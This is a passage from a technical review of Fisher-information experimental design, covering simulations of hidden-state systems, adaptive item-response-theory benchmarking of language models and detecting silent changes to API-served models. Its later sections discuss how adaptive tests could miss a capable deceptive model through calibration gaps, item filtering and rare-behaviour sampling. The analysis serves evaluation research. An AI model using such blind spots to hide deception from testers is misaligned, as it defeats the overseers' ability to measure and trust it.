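FOFI did worse than choosing inputs at random, by more than five standard errors. If the state had been visible, its 1,000 steps would have provided Fisher information of about 1,420, giving a standard deviation of about 0.027. The actual standard deviation was three times that. Nearly all of POFI's advantage came from remembering one extra observation. The difference between POFI with m = 0 and random inputs was 5%, or about one standard error, though Thorbergsson and Hooker count it as an improvement too. The difference between m = 1 and m = 2 was far too small to measure.

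The short window therefore worked much better here than the theoretical bounds guarantee. But Thorbergsson and Hooker built this system to show FOFI failing, and they computed the policies from the true value of p, which a real experimenter would not know.

### A precise estimate of the wrong value

The largest gains come from a simulation by Hooker and colleagues of a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a barrier. The unknown parameter is the barrier's height, about 3.84 in the simulation. Left alone, the particle jitters near the bottom of one valley, where the barrier's height barely affects its motion. The experimenter can push it left or right. The policy, which averages over a uniform prior for the height between 2 and 5, pushes the particle towards the other valley, so it crosses the barrier repeatedly.

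With continuous, exact observations and 256 runs per condition, the policy reduced the standard deviation about 5-fold in runs of 4 time units (from 0.313 to 0.059) and about 14-fold in runs of 30 (from 0.289 to 0.021). With noisy observations every 0.25 time units, the reductions were about 6-fold and 12-fold. Without pushes, the longer runs hardly helped, because an unpushed particle practically never visits the informative region. Hooker and colleagues' formula gives a typical wait of more than e^900 time units between unaided crossings.

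The baseline was the best constant input, which was no push. Hooker and colleagues did not test a push that alternates on a fixed schedule, so the 14-fold figure combines the benefit of pushing the particle at all with the benefit of reacting to its position. They expect inputs that ignore the position to be less effective, which is plausible, but the simulation does not measure by how much.

Bias is a more serious problem. In the 30-unit runs with exact observations, the estimates under the adaptive policy averaged 4.225, about 0.39 too high, with a standard deviation of 0.021. An interval of two standard deviations around a typical estimate would run from about 4.18 to 4.27, far from the true value. The bias was almost the same without pushes, so the adaptive policy reduced the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and spread, only from 0.48 to 0.39. The bias appears even with exact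 observations, so measurement noise cannot be the main cause.

Hooker and colleagues suggest measuring the bias by simulation and correcting for it, which works if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the bias. Someone testing a language model would need a similarly faithful simulator of the model's responses. Without one, more informative inputs would narrow the reported interval around the wrong value.

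### When the informative states are visible

FOFI and POFI perform almost equally well on the neuron. In Thorbergsson and Hooker's simulation, the root-mean-square error for the calcium conductance was 0.372 under FOFI, 0.371 under POFI and 0.620 under a constant current typical of such experiments. For two other parameters, POFI's error was 3% and 11% lower than FOFI's. Thorbergsson and Hooker think the results are close because the voltage readings reveal so much about the hidden state.

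In the formula for the information, the information about the calcium conductance at any moment depends only on the voltage, which the electrode measures, and not on the unseen channels. An experimenter can therefore tell whether the neuron is in an informative state, whereas in the chain the experimenter has to guess whether the system has reached state 3. The best policy for the neuron holds the voltage near 20 millivolts for longer in each cycle and makes the neuron fire more often.

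Hiding part of the state can still do harm despite a near-tie. In Hooker and colleagues' own version of the neuron, hiding the channels and adding noise to the voltage raised the standard deviation under the adaptive policy from 0.0111 to 0.0158, which about doubles the variance. FOFI can badly overstate the information and still lead to good inputs, as long as the states it favours are also informative in the data collected.

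The gain from adaptive inputs also depends on the baseline. Hooker and colleagues compared their policy with the best of several constant currents and found that it reduced the standard deviation by 15%, equivalent to having about 1.37 times as much data. Thorbergsson and Hooker found a 40% reduction relative to a customary current, equivalent to 2.8 times as much data. The stronger baseline in the first comparison probably accounts for part of the difference, though the two simulations also differ in other respects, including the observation noise and the range of currents.

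The same pattern is clearer in a simulated tank of algae, which Hooker and colleagues chose as a marginal case. The experimenter controls how fast fresh medium flows through the tank and wants to know how the growth of the algae depends on nitrogen. At any constant flow that the algae can survive, the tank settles into a steady state that is already informative. After 30 days, with both algae and nitrogen measured, estimates under the adaptive policy had a standard deviation of 0.0044, against 0.0058 for the best constant flow. A constant flow just below the rate that washes out the algae gave 0.92, with 79% of the estimates outside the assumed range. Avoiding a bad constant flow therefore mattered far more than adapting the flow. In 4-day experiments, the adaptive policy's standard deviation was slightly higher than the best constant flow's (0.78 against 0.72), though the difference is within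 sampling error.

### Planning with the wrong prior

Thorbergsson and Hooker planned their chain and neuron experiments using the true parameter value. Their simulation of DNA copying is more realistic because the planning uses a prior over candidate values instead. The amount of DNA grows at each step, and the experimenter removes a chosen fraction and takes a noisy measurement of what is there. The unknown parameter is the half-saturation constant, which governs how growth slows as DNA accumulates. Its true value is 4.2, and the ten candidates range from 1.7 to 8.0. One prior weights them equally, and the other, which is deliberately inaccurate, puts 90% of its weight on 7.3.

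The table shows the root-mean-square error over 600 runs of 200 steps, with m = 1 for POFI. The best fixed input, which Thorbergsson and Hooker picked after trying several, had an error of 0.757.

| How the experimenter planned | FOFI | POFI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, no updating | 0.668 | 0.617 |
| Uniform prior, updated during the run | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| Inaccurate prior, no updating | 0.642 | 0.706 |
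| Inaccurate prior, updated during the run | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| True value known | 0.627 | 0.626 |

With a uniform prior, POFI reduced the error by 18.5% even without updating, about as much as collecting 50% more data would. With the inaccurate prior, it reduced the error by only 7%, which is less than two standard errors. Being confidently wrong about the parameter removed most of the benefit of planning, but it did not make the experiment worse than using a fixed input.

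Updating may well help, and Thorbergsson and Hooker report that it improved accuracy in most cases, but these runs are too few to establish it. If the runs are independent, none of the four changes from updating in the table exceeds two standard errors. Updating should repair a bad prior, but with the inaccurate prior it lowered POFI's error from 0.706 to 0.682 and raised FOFI's from 0.642 to 0.682. FOFI did better with the inaccurate prior than with the uniform one, which Thorbergsson and Hooker attribute to the narrower prior, but the difference is only about one standard error.

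### Larger systems

The simulations so far have one unknown parameter and at most two state variables, because the memory needed to store a full policy grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Later methods don't tabulate a policy, and researchers have used them on larger systems. *ASID* trains a robot's exploration policy by trial and error in a simulator. *Online Bayesian Experimental Design for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* chooses each input by its expected information gain. Ho, Jamgochian and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning*, treat unknown parameters as hidden state variables and plan with beliefs they assume are normally distributed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, explore with robots that have dozens of unknown physical parameters.

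| Work and system | State | Unknown parameters | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ASID*: balancing a rod | Visible | A few | Random exploration | Tilt of 0–0.7°, against 4–15° |
| *Online Bayesian Experimental Design for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems*: epidemic, moving source, harvested population | 4, 3 and 1 variables, hidden | 2 in each | Random inputs | Information gain higher by 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 |
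| Ho and colleagues: pole balanced on a cart | 4 variables, partly hidden | 1 | Random inputs | Remaining variance 18% lower |
| Ho and colleagues: aircraft | 4 variables, partly hidden | 8 | Random inputs | Remaining variance 51% lower |
| Yu and colleagues: four robots | Visible | 31 to 119 | Two simpler Fisher objectives | Prediction error 22% and 35% lower |

The systems with the most parameters are ones whose state is visible. Hidden states reduced the benefit of planned inputs in Ho and colleagues' simulations, which used 150 runs per condition. Planned inputs lowered the remaining variance by 45% for the cart and 75% for the aircraft when the whole state was visible, compared with 18% and 51% with hidden states, as shown in the table.

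Ho and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which their planner also had to perform a task, such as keeping the pole upright. They compared it with a conventional controller that updated its parameter estimates but did not seek information. With partly hidden states, the remaining variance for the cart was nearly the same, at 0.140 for the planner and 0.145 for the controller. For the aircraft, the planner's remaining variance was slightly higher, at 22.6 against 20.7, although it performed the task better. Planning for information adds little when ordinary operation already exposes the parameters.

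The gains from online Bayesian design are moderate. With two parameters and a nearly normal posterior, an extra 0.30 nats of information gain is equivalent to about 35% more data, and an extra 0.20 nats to about 22%. These figures come from information gain estimated under the assumed model, not from the error of the parameter estimates. The method chooses one step at a time, and its "oracle" comparison only searches more thoroughly for the best single step, so it does not show what planning ahead would add. In the epidemic and moving-source examples, the inputs affect only the measurements, so the experimenter cannot influence any hidden state.

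The epidemic example also shows how hard long schedules are to optimise. After 150 steps, a schedule optimised in advance had gained 3.55, compared with 4.52 for random inputs. The best possible schedule cannot be worse than the average random one, so the search probably failed to find it.

Yu and colleagues address the trace's weakness when there are several parameters. Their method finds the directions in parameter space that the data can determine, selects a small set of parameters that covers them, and counts only the information about each one that the others cannot explain. In a constructed example, two parameters each have an information of 10, with a cross term of 9. The trace for the pair is 20, but if both parameters are unknown, the information about the first is only 10 − 9²/10 = 1.9.

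Across 25 random seeds per setting, this objective improved predictions of the robots' motion by 35% compared with the trace over all parameters and by 22% compared with the trace over the selected ones. The error in the parameters themselves barely changed in most settings. For a four-legged robot at the lowest noise level, the parameter error was about 8.5 under all three objectives, while the prediction error was 0.29 under this objective and 0.60 and 1.19 under the other two. The last figure has an uncertainty of 0.95, so the average gains partly reflect erratic results from the simpler objectives. Yu and colleagues explain the pattern by showing that a few parameters matter disproportionately. For a humanoid robot, the method selected 16 of 119 parameters, which accounted for 53% of the prediction error. A similar result for a language model would help someone who wants to predict its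 behaviour, but not someone who wants to measure a particular trait.

### If the assumed response law is wrong

The chain, particle, neuron and DNA simulations generate their data from the same family of equations that the planner and the estimator use. This makes them good tests of planning, because a difference between two policies cannot come from one having a better model. But they provide no evidence that the equations describe a real neuron or DNA reaction. Mathematical guarantees can have the same limitation. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2024) proves that the extra control loss from using estimated parameters falls in inverse proportion to the number of exploration rounds, but the proof assumes a visible state, a correct family of equations and inputs that can identify the parameters.

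ASID's experiments with a physical robot arm are a stronger test, because real objects may not follow the simulator's equations. The arm explored an object for one episode, estimated its properties and then attempted a task. It balanced a rod in 6 of 9 attempts and slid a puck into a target zone in 7 of 10. A baseline policy, trained on a wide range of simulated properties but without exploring the real object, succeeded in 0 of 9 rod attempts and 3 of 10 puck attempts. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the puck result about 18% of the time. The results suggest that the simulated physics was close enough for estimation to help. They do not show that exploring for Fisher information beats other exploration on real objects, because the baseline did not explore.

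For language models, the response law is usually a fitted curve with much less support than the laws of mechanics. Suppose a tester uses the earlier curve for ability θ and question difficulty, under which a model answers half the questions correctly when the two are equal. But the questions are multiple choice, and the model guesses correctly a quarter of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Following the optimal design, the tester keeps choosing questions whose difficulty equals the current estimate of θ. The estimate settles 0.69 above the true ability, because that is the difficulty at which the model answers half the questions correctly. After 400 questions, the tester would report a standard error of only 0.1.

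A simulation that draws its answers from the assumed curve would not reveal this error. Real answers at the chosen difficulty would not reveal it either, because the curve predicts 50% correct and the tester observes 50%. Questions that look uninformative under the assumed curve would reveal it. If the tester added 20 questions that were 3 units harder, the curve would predict about one correct answer, but the model would answer about five correctly.

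## Adaptive benchmark tests of language models

The response curve in that example comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare people who answer different questions. Several research groups now use it to test language models, choosing each question by its Fisher information given the answers so far. Their experiments show how well this method works when the parameter is the only unknown.

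### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In item response theory, each model has an ability θ and each test question, or item, has a difficulty b. The one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model, is the curve used earlier, p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

p = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ−b))

An item's discrimination measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. Weak and strong models do about equally well on an item with low discrimination, sometimes because its answer key is wrong.

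The slope of the curve is now a·p(1−p), so the earlier formula for the information about θ gives

I(θ) = a²·[p(1−p)]² · 1/(p(1−p)) = a²·p(1−p)

With a = 1, this is p(1−p), the reciprocal of the information about p itself. The two are reciprocals because the curve flattens at both ends. As p approaches 0 or 1, the variance of an answer shrinks in proportion to p(1−p), which makes p easier to estimate. But the squared slope of the curve shrinks faster, in proportion to the square of p(1−p), so the answers depend less on ability.

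For a model of ability 0 and items with a = 1, an item of difficulty 0 has p = 0.5 and provides information of 0.25, while an item of difficulty 3 has p ≈ 0.047 and provides about 0.045. After 100 items, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.20 with the easier items and 0.47 with the harder ones. The pass rate is more precise with the harder items (a standard error of 0.021 against 0.050), but the same error in the pass rate corresponds to a much larger error in the ability estimate. Matching the precision of 100 items of difficulty 0 would take about 553 items of difficulty 3.

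Choosing the right difficulty matters more when discrimination is high. An item with a = 2 provides information of 1 when its difficulty equals the model's ability, four times as much as an item with a = 1. When its difficulty is 3 units above the model's ability, it provides only 0.010, less than a quarter as much as an item with a = 1 at the same difficulty.

To use these formulas, a tester needs the parameters of every item. Testers usually get them by calibration, which means fitting the curves to the answers of many earlier models and then holding the item parameters fixed. A new model starts with a mid-range ability estimate. The tester gives the model the item with the most information at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

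### Why one-step selection is enough

Each item runs in a fresh context, so no item can move the model into a more or less informative state. The theory also assumes local independence, meaning that a model's answers are independent given its ability θ. The information from different items therefore adds up to the same total in any order. If the tester knew θ, the best test of n items would be the n items with the most information at θ, and POMDP planning would be unnecessary.

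Independence can fail even when the model remembers nothing between questions. Suppose a test's 100 items are 20 groups of five near-copies, and a model that gets one copy right gets all five right. The test contains only 20 separate pieces of evidence. With well-matched items, the actual standard error would be 0.45, but the formula would give 0.20.

Planning could still help in one way. Because θ is unknown, an early question might be worth asking to improve the choice of later ones. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025), in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, prove that ignoring this benefit makes almost no difference in a long test. They assume a single ability, independent answers and a known response function f, with p = f(θ−x) for a question of difficulty x. They also assume that f is smooth and strictly increasing, and that questions that are far too easy or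 too hard carry almost no information. The tester can choose any difficulty in a continuous range that includes the best one.

After each answer, their algorithm estimates the model's ability as the level at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. It then asks the question that would be most informative at that level. The model has a 50% chance of answering that question correctly under the logistic curve, and about a 75% chance under another curve they consider.

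Let I* be the information from the best question. For a small error margin ε, the chance that the estimate misses θ by more than ε after T questions shrinks roughly as

e^(−T·I*·ε²/2)

No method whose error eventually vanishes can have a faster rate, apart from terms that are negligible for small ε. One-step selection therefore does as well in the long run as a tester who knew the best question from the start. This is difficult to prove because choosing good questions requires a good estimate, which itself depends on having asked good questions. Kim and colleagues resolve this circularity by showing that a short initial phase makes the estimate accurate enough that nearly all later questions are close to optimal.

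They prove a matching result for tests that stop once the chance of an error larger than ε is at most δ. These tests need about 2·ln(1/δ)/(I*·ε²) questions on average. For the logistic curve and ε = 0.2, each tenfold reduction in δ should add about 460 questions, and in their simulations it added about 489.

In the simulations with δ = 5%, the adaptive test needed 792 questions on average, compared with 785 for a test that always asked the best question and 849 for one that chose difficulties at random between −1 and 1. The random test needed only 7% more questions than the adaptive test because the true ability was 0 and every question was reasonably close to it. Under the information formula, a test with difficulties spread evenly between −5 and 5 would need about 2.5 times as many questions as one that used only the best difficulty, so adaptive selection helps most when a large share of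 the questions are much too easy or too hard.

The theorem does not cover several abilities or a wrong response function, both of which Kim and colleagues leave to future work. It also does not cover short tests or cover real benchmarks, whose items are limited in number and differ in discrimination.

### Savings on capability benchmarks

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested the one-step rule on real benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on each of six benchmarks, then tested six other language models at dozens of points during training. Their main measure was how well a result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The table gives the average error in predicted rank, so lower is better.

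| Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

More than half of the improvement at each test length came from the scoring, which weights items differently. Adaptive item selection added a useful amount in short tests and almost nothing at 500 items. Selection had a larger effect on stability. With 500 items and the same scoring, scores fluctuated less than half as much between training checkpoints under adaptive selection as under random selection (4.9 against 10.9).

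Adaptive selection also chose fewer mislabelled questions, averaging 0.01 per 100-item test drawn from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, and an item's information scales with the square of its discrimination, so adaptive selection rarely chooses them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated on more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once the standard error was small enough. Their curves have a third parameter for the chance of a lucky guess. Guessing lowers the information an item provides. If a model guesses correctly a quarter of the time, an item with a = 1 and difficulty equal to the model's ability provides 0.15 instead of 0.25.

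On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the adaptive test used 48 items on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.064, against 0.103 for 100 random items. It was less accurate than larger sets of items at predicting the ordinary percentage score. It was off by 2.3 percentage points, against 2.1 for 100 random items and 1.7 for MetaBench, a published fixed subset of 154 items. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, 48 random items would probably have been off by about 3 points, so adaptive selection probably still helped, though less than it did for estimating ability.

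The reported precision deserves some caution. With a standard error of 0.1 or less, the average error should be at most about 0.08, but on two other benchmarks, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, it was about 0.16 at that stopping threshold. This may be because some tests reached the 500-item limit before meeting the threshold, but curves that fit the answers imperfectly could also explain it.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) pursued the harder goal of predicting a model's scores on tasks it had not yet attempted. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items and described each model by one general ability and three more specific ones. They chose each item to reduce the average variance of the predictions as much as possible, a criterion called V-optimality. After 16 items, the predicted scores on 112 held-out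 tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

The error was still between 5 and 6 points after 128 items, so adding more items of the same kind could not remove most of the error that remained after 16. The calibration models had also answered the held-out tasks, so the result does not extend to tasks on which no earlier model has been tested. When the items were chosen all at once, a separate regression for each task became more accurate than the ability model at 1,024 items.

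Items also differ greatly in how many tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) they use. Choosing items by their information per expected token reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing items by low token count alone did not work well.

### Where random or fixed subsets do as well

The advantage over random selection shrinks as the test gets longer. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measures the smallest difference in accuracy that a subset can detect consistently. With 10 MMLU items, this difference was 20 points for random items and 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks, a fixed subset built with item response theory. With 500 items, it was 2 points for both. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that BestRand, a method based on random subsets, does best when few calibration models are available and stays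 close to the strongest alternatives even with thousands.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues to six safety benchmarks, with mixed results. They compared each short test's ranking of ten held-out models with the full benchmark's ranking. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. The fixed-subset column shows the best of five methods for each benchmark, which a tester could not have picked in advance.

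| Benchmark | Content | Items asked | Adaptive | Best fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Adversarial prompts | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Adversarial dialogues | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
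| SimpleSafety | Short screening test | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | Biology relevant to weapons | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The adaptive test's 99.9% reduction in items on AIR-Bench is less impressive when compared with random selection, which reached a correlation of 0.93 with 38 items, a 99.3% reduction. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test remained below that with more than 3,000. Poor calibration is one likely cause. Only 29 models had answered SafetyBench, and ten were held out, which left 19 to estimate the parameters of 11,435 items. Choosing the items with the highest estimated discriminations from so many rough estimates tends to select overestimates. But calibration cannot be the whole explanation, because the adaptive test did well on WMDP-Bio, which had equally few models.

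In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent in daily use, whose developers keep changing its models, prompts and tools. A full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. They calibrated on 287 runs from the first four weeks and tested on 287 later runs. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points. The fixed subset takes one question from each level of difficulty.

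| Questions asked | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 |
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 75 | 3.49 | 3.05 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

With up to 75 questions, choosing the most informative question each time did worse than choosing at random. The one-parameter rule mostly picks questions the agent has an even chance of passing. The tester then has to predict the results on all the other questions from the fitted curve, and a single ability estimate apparently did not predict them well.

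An adaptive test with several abilities and a separate discrimination for each question had a lower error than random selection at every length, including 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra abilities and how much from the discriminations. She and Lin still deployed the fixed subsets. An adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, whereas a fixed subset can run in parallel and lets developers compare versions on the same questions.

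A fixed subset was also competitive for summaries, translations and other tasks with graded scores. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes/no outcome with a normal distribution whose mean μ follows the logistic curve and whose variance is k·μ(1−μ). The main part of the information is then μ(1−μ)/k, so the same selection rule applies. They ranked four held-out models at a time, allowing about 20 items per model. The adaptive test ordered about 87% of pairs correctly, the fixed subset 86% and random selection 81%. Across nine combinations of task and metric, the adaptive test and the fixed subset each came first in four.

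Calibration requires many models to answer the whole benchmark beforehand. In Balkır and colleagues' study, the savings made up for this initial work only after about 70 further evaluations. Adaptive testing would save nothing for a tester who wants to examine one model once on an uncalibrated benchmark.

### From ability to a hidden property

All these studies estimate a quantity that summarises benchmark performance, and naming it after a trait does not show that it measures that trait. On WMDP-Bio, Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct biology answer as unsafe, so a model can have high "safety ability" because it knows little biology. Similarly, in a test for a tendency to deceive, a two-parameter curve might fit the answers well while θ measured something else that varied across the calibration models, such as how well they followed instructions.

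Calibration is the most immediate obstacle. Item parameters come from differences between earlier models, so if none of those models deceived anyone, a tester cannot tell from the data which items detect deception. Common filtering rules make this worse. Spagliardi and colleagues drop items whose variance across models is 0.01 or less. In a pool of 100 models, this rule would remove an item on which only one model behaves differently, because its variance is 0.0099. Their own pools were smaller, so the rule removed only items on which every model agreed. Li and colleagues drop items that correlate weakly with the total score, which makes sense for a test of ability but could remove the items that expose a capable, deceptive model. A tester could train some models to deceive and calibrate on those, but the parameters would then describe that particular kind of deception.

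Very safe models are also hard to tell apart. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, and their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues take this spread to mean that fitted abilities distinguish the models more finely than raw scores do. But a model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 items gave only one unsafe reply, so the highest estimates depend on very few unsafe replies and on the assumed prior.

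Deception probably also involves more than one dimension, because a model needs both the skill to deceive and the inclination. On safety, Spagliardi and colleagues similarly note that a model may resist direct harmful requests but remain vulnerable to instructions hidden in its input. If every item depends on the same combination of skill and inclination, adding items cannot separate them, as in the earlier example of ability and readiness to comply. Statistical models with several abilities can help. They improved results for She and Lin and for Krumdick and colleagues, but did worse for Hofmann and colleagues. Even with such models, a trait that hardly varied among the calibration models will not appear as a dimension, and V-optimal selection gives little weight to a trait that hardly affects scores on the target tasks.

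Item difficulties can also change for a new kind of model. If a new training method made every item one unit easier than its recorded difficulty, the ability estimate would be one unit too high and, as in the earlier example of lucky guesses, the answers to the chosen items would not reveal the error. If only some kinds of item became easier, a test that mixed several kinds could reveal the change, but a test that quickly narrowed its selection might not.

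The measured effects of such changes range from modest to severe. When Li and colleagues calibrated on older models and tested on newer ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. When Balkır and colleagues held out three families of models, the average rank correlation was 0.76 for the adaptive test and 0.63 for the fixed subset. On one TruthfulQA metric, the fixed subset's correlation was −0.33, which they describe as roughly reverse order, but with only three models this means that it ranked two of the three pairs wrongly. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which is about choosing whole benchmarks instead of items, reports that a mutual-information criterion fell behind on models released after the selection, while a criterion that favours representative benchmarks stayed at or near the top.

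Hofmann and colleagues describe a related limit for models stronger than any in the calibration set. Items that no earlier model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test quickly reaches them and then cannot rank them by difficulty. They recommend recalibrating regularly. The same problem would arise in testing for a hidden property such as deception if a model deceived in situations where no earlier model did.

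Even with correct item parameters, the most informative items may not represent the situations a tester cares about. Li and colleagues recommend balancing the content of short tests to avoid concentrating on a narrow skill. Rare behaviour poses a more basic problem that balancing topics would not fix. Suppose prompts vary in how strongly they tempt a model to deceive, and an adaptive test concentrates on those where it deceives half the time. Ordinary prompts are 5 units less tempting, and the logistic curve predicts deception on 0.67% of them. A normal curve, scaled so that it never differs from the logistic by more than one percentage point, predicts 0.17%. Answers near the 50% point could hardly distinguish the two curves, but a sample of 2,000 ordinary prompts could, since about 13 deceptions would be expected under the logistic curve and 3 under the normal. The adaptive test would skip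 those prompts because each provides about one-fortieth of the information of a prompt at the 50% point.

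## Detecting changes in models served to the public

Unlike an adaptive benchmark test, checking whether a served model has changed does not require response curves fitted to the answers of many earlier models. Companies that offer language models through an API (an interface that takes prompts over the internet and returns answers) can replace a model, compress it or alter its hidden instructions without telling customers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use Fisher information to work out which prompts would reveal such a change.

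### The signal in one token

Let θ₀ be the model's weights when the tester first samples it and θ₁ its weights later. The null hypothesis is θ₀ = θ₁, and the alternative is θ₀ ≠ θ₁. The test should rarely raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and it should need few requests. The tester sees only text, and the analysis uses only the first token of each answer.

For one prompt, let p list the probabilities of the possible first tokens, leaving out the last one because it follows from the others. Over n independent requests, the observed frequencies average p and have covariance F/n, where

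F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the covariance of a single sampled token, so F⁻¹ is the Fisher information about p. With two possible tokens, F⁻¹ is 1/(p(1−p)), the Fisher information of a yes/no trial.

Now suppose the weights move from θ to θ + εh. The unit vector h gives the direction of the change, meaning which weights move and in what proportions, and ε gives its size. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of p with respect to the weights. For small ε, the probabilities shift by about εJh. Dividing the squared shift by the sampling noise, in matrix form, gives

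(εJh)ᵀ (F/n)⁻¹ (εJh) = nε² · hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh

Chauvin and colleagues call the last factor the squared signal-to-noise ratio, SNR². It is also the Fisher information that one sampled token carries about ε when ε is near zero. They prove that for small changes this number alone determines how well the best possible test can perform. If the tester accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, catching 90% of changes takes about 8.6/(ε²·SNR²) requests.

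The tester knows neither J nor h, so the formula cannot rank prompts directly. The last step of the network provides a way around this. A language model gives each token i a number z_i, its logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes p_i proportional to e^(z_i/τ). The temperature τ controls how random the output is. If ż_i is the rate at which the change moves logit i, the signal simplifies to

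hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh = Var(ż)/τ²

where the variance is over tokens drawn from p.

Lowering the temperature τ means dividing the variance by a smaller τ², but it also concentrates the probability on the top token, which shrinks the variance. If the top token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the variance shrinks in proportion to e^(−Δ/τ) or faster. This shrinks the signal more than dividing by τ² increases it, so the signal goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the top, the probability stays split between them and the signal grows without limit, unless the change moves all the tied logits at the same rate. A change in a random direction has zero probability of doing so. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt with tied top tokens a border input.

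This argument doesn't require a fitted response law, because the softmax is known exactly. A tie makes a prompt sensitive to almost every h, so the tester doesn't have to guess what kind of change to expect. However, the theory is local, meaning it covers small changes, and a large change can also replace the top token on a prompt without a tie. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), as the temperature approaches zero, two models' output distributions for a prompt become identical if their top tokens agree and completely different if they don't.

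### An example with two tokens

In a constructed example, only tokens A and B are possible, A's logit exceeds B's by g, and the change widens this gap at a rate of 1. At temperature τ, the probability of A is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)), and SNR² = p(1−p)/τ².

| Temperature τ | SNR² with a tie (g = 0) | SNR² with a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

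Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.02. At τ = 1, the tied prompt's probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.505, and the tester needs about 86,000 requests to detect it. At τ = 0.01, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The formula then gives about nine requests, although its small-change approximation is less accurate for a jump that large.

This is the formula for the information in a benchmark item, a²p(1−p), with 1/τ in place of the discrimination a. A border input is like an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability, except that the tester can raise the discrimination by lowering the temperature. A near-tie also works if the temperature isn't too low. For a gap g, the best temperature is about 0.42g, which gives an SNR² of about 0.44/g².

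### Finding and monitoring border inputs

Two real numbers are almost never exactly equal, but rounding on a computer can make them equal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how logit gaps vary in a small model. In bfloat16, a common number format, the smallest variation they could observe was 0.0625, so many close logits round to the same value. Servers also process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of the result. In the slightly finer float16 format, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of which had a logit gap below 0.05.

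A border input can therefore give varying answers even at temperature zero, partly because of other customers' traffic, and these answers are not quite the independent samples that the theory assumes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, and they describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths. A change in a provider's traffic might thus alter the mix of answers even if the weights stay the same.

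Chauvin and colleagues' method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds these prompts by trial and error. The tester sends very short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps any that produce more than one answer as border inputs. If two answers are equally likely, three tries produce both with probability 0.75. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. For each later check, the tester sends all five prompts three times, which takes 15 requests.

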